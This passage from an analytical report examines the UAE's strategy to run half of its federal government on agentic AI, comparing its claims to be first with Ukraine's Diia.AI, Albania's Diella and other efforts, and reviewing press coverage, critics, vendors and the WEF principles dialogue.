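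For such a decision, the most useful rule would keep a resident's existing visa valid until an officer has decided the complaint. The spouse could then keep working and would owe no fines, and the ICP, which can correct the mistake, would have a reason to answer quickly.

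## The claim to be first, and how other countries received the plan

Several governments are building AI agents, and more than one claims to be first. The UAE made its claim the day it announced the plan, but officials have since worded it differently.

### What the UAE claims

In April Sheikh Mohammed said that his would be the first government in the world "to largely deploy" agentic AI across its sectors and operations, according to Dubai Media Office. "Largely" could mean on a large scale or in most of government, though the plan covers only half. On 18 May he said the UAE would be the first government to use agentic AI in 50 per cent of its services and operations, Dubai Media Office reported. Two days later, Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026) described the target as positioning the UAE to be the first government "to achieve this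 transformation". All three statements are forecasts that depend on the UAE doing this before any other government.

The November claim is about a strategy that already exists. The state news agency, in a text published by Gulf News, calls the newly approved plan the world's first government strategy for agentic AI. In the same text, Sheikh Mohammed calls it "the first comprehensive government strategy", which could mean only the UAE's first. Faisal took it that way. In the Arabic post that Al Bayan published, he called the strategy comprehensive but left out the word "first".

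A government could be the first to announce such a plan, adopt a strategy, give the public an agent, or move half of its work to agents, and the UAE's record differs on each.

### Announcements and strategies

Ukraine announced a similar ambition seven months earlier. In September 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, said the country wanted to become the world's first "agentic state", according to *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. An agentic state reorganises its work around AI agents. In *Diia.AI*, Fedorov also set a goal of being among the top three countries in developing AI and using it in the public sector by 2030.

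Neither ambition includes a target share of services to convert. The UAE may well have been the first to set a percentage and a two-year deadline. These make its plan easier to check than Ukraine's, since a place in the top three depends on who does the ranking.

Whether the UAE's strategy is the first depends on what counts as a strategy. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, but it is guidance for organisations on using agents safely, not a plan for converting ministries. If a strategy has to cover a government's own work, the UAE's claim is plausible. Being first is also a modest achievement, since the UAE adopted the strategy seven months after it started the project.

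### Agents that the public can use

The UAE's federal government is clearly behind Ukraine in providing public services through an AI agent. Diia, Ukraine's portal and app for public services, introduced an assistant named Diia.AI in September 2025. A user could type a request for an income certificate and receive the document by email and in their Diia account. Estonia, Singapore and the UK already had government assistants, but GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world’s first government AI agent* credits Ukraine with the first agent to provide a service directly in the chat.

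In May 2026 the assistant was added to the phone app, offering residence certificates for adults and children. It was still in open beta, with the public helping to test it. It also notifies drivers of new traffic fines and gives them a link to pay. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) says that the assistant uses Google's Gemini model and that personal data stays inside Diia's secured systems.

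These services require little judgment. An income certificate repeats what a register already contains, so an AI model could recognise the request and a fixed program could do the rest. Abu Dhabi's AutoGov goes further with fines because it can pay them. It started only a month after Diia.AI, but it belongs to an emirate rather than the federal government. The four federal agents launched in May 2026 mostly help employees, and Mira is due in March 2027, eighteen months after Diia.AI started.

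By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had tried Diia.AI, but it had issued only just over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). That is about three per hundred users. In November, the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, wrote in a column for the same outlet that the agent had helped 3.7 million people in about 100 days. The phone app presumably explains much of the growth, but "helped" might include anyone who asked a single question.

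Ukraine shares one of the UAE's problems. According to razomua.media's *Million in a Week*, the ministry publishes figures on reach and speed, but no error rate and no procedure for appealing against the agent's actions. Someone issued a wrong certificate could lose a loan or a benefit.

The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in an international database, also uses the words "world's first". Ukraine's own contact point submitted the entry, so it isn't independent confirmation. An OECD analyst later updated it, but that doesn't mean the OECD tested the claim.

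Albania could dispute the claim to be first. Its assistant, Diella, began helping people obtain documents on the state's online portal in January 2025, eight months before Diia.AI. By September 2025 it had helped to issue about 36,600 documents, according to Albanian government figures. It is debatable whether Diella was an agent or a guide to existing forms. It became famous when the Prime Minister, Edi Rama, named it the minister responsible for public procurement and promised to hand tenders over to it in stages. The title doesn't show how much of a decision the software makes, and under the presidential decree Rama remained responsible for Diella.

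| Government | System | Function | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Diella, January 2025 | Helps people obtain state documents | Rama announced a role in tenders in September 2025 |
| Ukraine | Diia.AI, September 2025 | Issues certificates and sends links to pay fines | 3.7 million people helped in about 100 days, by November 2026 |
| Estonia | Bürokratt, a network of chatbots | Answers questions about public services | Still no agentic state app in November 2026 |
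| Singapore | Apps that civil servants build with AI | Mostly support officials' own work | Hundreds of apps by November 2026 |
| UAE, federal | Four agents, May 2026 | Mostly help employees | Mira due in March 2027 |

### Half of a government

The November 2026 entries for Estonia and Singapore come from Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government. In 2025 he co-founded the Agentic State initiative, which studies how AI agents could change public administration. Its first white paper came out that May, with contributors from Germany, Estonia and the World Bank. An expanded version followed in October, with Fedorov among the contributors.

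Governments were using agents in hundreds of cases before the initiative. But a true agentic state requires changing the whole system, which Ilves said in November no country had done. He considers the race to be first mostly marketing and would rather see a group of countries learn from one another.

Ilves has reasons to favour both leading claimants, since he used to advise Fedorov on AI and spoke at the UAE government's retreat in May. His judgement that no country has yet succeeded is therefore more convincing, but his ranking of Ukraine among the five most active countries deserves more caution.

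He also said that every government agency in the UAE now uses at least one working agent. If so, that is real progress since May, when the federal government launched its first four agents. But it doesn't show how close the UAE is to running half of its federal government on agents, since one agent may handle very little of an agency's work.

Ilves expects a slower timetable than the Cabinet's, with savings of time and money within one or two years but the full results only after several. He thinks the technology will be less of an obstacle than changing fields such as healthcare and justice. If he is right, the UAE could report good savings by April 2028 and still be far from the new model of government it promised.

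### How the press reported the plan

Much of the foreign coverage repeats official text. For example, webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), published for Indian readers, credits both the Indian news agency ANI and WAM, the UAE's state agency. WAM also supplied the Gulf News article on the November strategy and the Aletihad report of Al Gergawi's speech, so a claim that appears in all three articles still has only one source.

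Some publications qualified the claim. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* follows the official account closely, but says the UAE would be first only "if the timeline is met". In May, the same publication's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries* put the country "among the first governments worldwide" to attempt this. India's The Week attributed the claim to the UAE and made it conditional on the plan succeeding.

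A Fox News columnist in the United States called the plan one of the most aggressive moves yet in the global AI race. The columnist said the UAE had a detailed plan in place, although the April announcement included no budget or list of services. The column also covered worries about accountability, privacy, bias and public trust, but it attributed them to unnamed critics and the reply to unnamed supporters. The column is better evidence of what worries Americans about AI in government than of any problem in the UAE. The columnist expected similar experiments in American states and cities.

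Coverage in the UAE's own press was warmer. According to the headline of Ibrahim's article in Aletihad, experts predicted that the plan could turn government into an "engine of economic speed".

### Critics and commentators

The best-known criticism came within days of the announcement. Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the plan reckless in an April opinion article for Project Syndicate that ran in the Taipei Times and other newspapers. They argued that nobody will be accountable. Because the UAE presents itself as a digital model for the world, they also expect other governments to feel pressure to copy the plan, and people far from the Gulf to suffer as a result.

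They also objected to judging ministries by how fast they adopt AI, which they called "a vendor's metric". A software vendor wants customers to install its product quickly, while a government has a duty of care to the people affected.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh were responding mainly to Sheikh Mohammed's words, because the government had not yet launched any agents or published its framework for ministries. They did not oppose AI in government in principle, and they thought the UAE had the money, talent and political stability to set a global standard with systems that support human decisions instead of replacing them.

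In August The Week asked what India could learn from the UAE. India already has national platforms for identity, payments and documents, and the magazine suggested that agents could use them to coordinate welfare claims or licence renewals across departments. But it wanted people to keep making the consequential decisions, because an agent that wrongly stopped a pension could do serious harm. The UAE's plan did attract interest, as the critics feared, but the magazine's advice was close to theirs. The Indian government might draw a different lesson.

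Specialists disagree about how fast to adopt agents. Participants in ORF Middle East's roundtable wanted certification and legislation before large-scale use. Ilves thinks the main risk is doing nothing, because criminals already use agents to break into computer systems and impersonate people their victims trust. He thinks a government that responds at human speed will be too slow. This is a strong argument for using AI in cyber defence, but not for having agents decide visa applications.

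They also disagree about where to begin. The roundtable favoured simple services such as parking. Ilves argues that older software already handles clearly defined procedures well, and that agents add the most where a case needs judgement, such as a building permit. He cites a Ukrainian system, DIAM, that cut the time to get a construction certificate to 15 minutes. The hard cases offer the largest gains, but an error in a building permit is much harder to undo than one in a parking permit.

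### Suppliers and rival governments

Companies that sell to governments have little reason to settle who was first, because each new contest between governments brings them customers. In May 2026 a Google vice president, Annette Kroeber-Riel, said the company was proud that its technology was the foundation of the "world's first national AI assistant", meaning Ukraine's. In November Google Cloud became one of the 17 partners in the UAE's FedAI platform. Microsoft, which helped Albania build Diella, is also a partner.

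Gokulan's list of FedAI partners and Ata's list of companies that will train federal employees are useful for judging praise of the plan, because a company on either list would lose business by saying that the target was too high or the deadline too short. Such a company may still be right that the UAE is ahead, and its engineers probably know more about the agents than any journalist does.

Three weeks after the UAE's announcement, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation defended the country's own claim to be first. Without mentioning the UAE, it wrote that Ukraine "remains the first country" with a national assistant that acts proactively and delivers services in the chat.

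Ukraine is also promoting its approach abroad. The Kyiv Independent's *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services* presents Diia as an example for others, and in September Valeria Koval, the deputy digital minister, told WIRED Greece about the move to an agentic state. Governments looking for a model can now consider Ukraine, a democracy at war, as well as the UAE, a rich monarchy. Ukraine's budget will probably be the more realistic guide for most countries.

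### The UAE's attempt to set a standard

At the May retreat, Sheikh Mohammed called the project "a model that will inspire the world", according to the Dubai Media Office. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, predicted that early adopters would lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness, while slower governments would fall further behind. His prediction helps explain why the UAE cares about being first, since a high ranking can attract investors well before anyone has measured how accurate the agents are.

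Ilves led a session there on how agents are changing the work of governments. He presented successful examples from around the world, and the session covered how governments that lead a change differ from those that merely adapt to it. The official account describes him as a speaker and doesn't mention any continuing role in the project. A foreign expert gives an event like this some authority, but his talk wasn't an evaluation of the UAE's plan.

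The most direct attempt to set a standard began on 13 October 2026, when the UAE and the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, opened a dialogue in Dubai to draft the Global Principles for Strategy in the Agentic AI Era. The dialogue coincided with a meeting of young leaders and is part of a longer partnership between the two on forecasting and government strategy. Huda Al Hashimi, a deputy minister of Cabinet affairs, said the aim was to bring together experts and decision-makers to develop shared principles that can keep pace with AI, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era*.

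The principles are narrower than the title may suggest, as they are meant to guide how governments and large institutions plan and make strategic decisions. For example, an agent might compare forecasts of water demand before a ministry decides where to build a desalination plant. The principles might not help a family whose visa an agent had refused.

The Forum has no power over governments, so its principles will matter only if countries choose to use them. The partnership gives the UAE access to officials and companies from many countries, which it wouldn't get by publishing a national document. But the UAE is also helping to write principles that others could later use to judge its project. The Forum could show its independence by including requirements that the UAE doesn't yet meet, such as publishing error rates before and after a government introduces agents.

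### Outside audits and similar targets

The UAE has announced continuous assessment and a control tower, both internal. Its official accounts don't mention an outside audit of the project's progress, and Ilves's remark about one agent in every agency is an observer's impression.

It is also hard to tell whether another government has since adopted a comparable target. Faisal wrote in late November that no other government had put one in writing, but he wrote for a small Pakistani technology site and didn't explain how he had checked. He also described the 17 FedAI partners as some of the world's biggest technology companies, though they include small firms such as Arabic.AI. Ukraine has an ambitious goal for 2030, but it is for a place in a ranking rather than a share of government to run on agentic AI.

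Even with an audit, the claim to be first would depend on how the UAE counts. The November wording, "supported by" agentic AI, is so loose that another country could apply it to its own offices and find that it had passed 50 per cent earlier without ever setting a target. A stricter test, such as requiring an agent to complete the procedure, would make the target harder to reach but the claim to be first much stronger.
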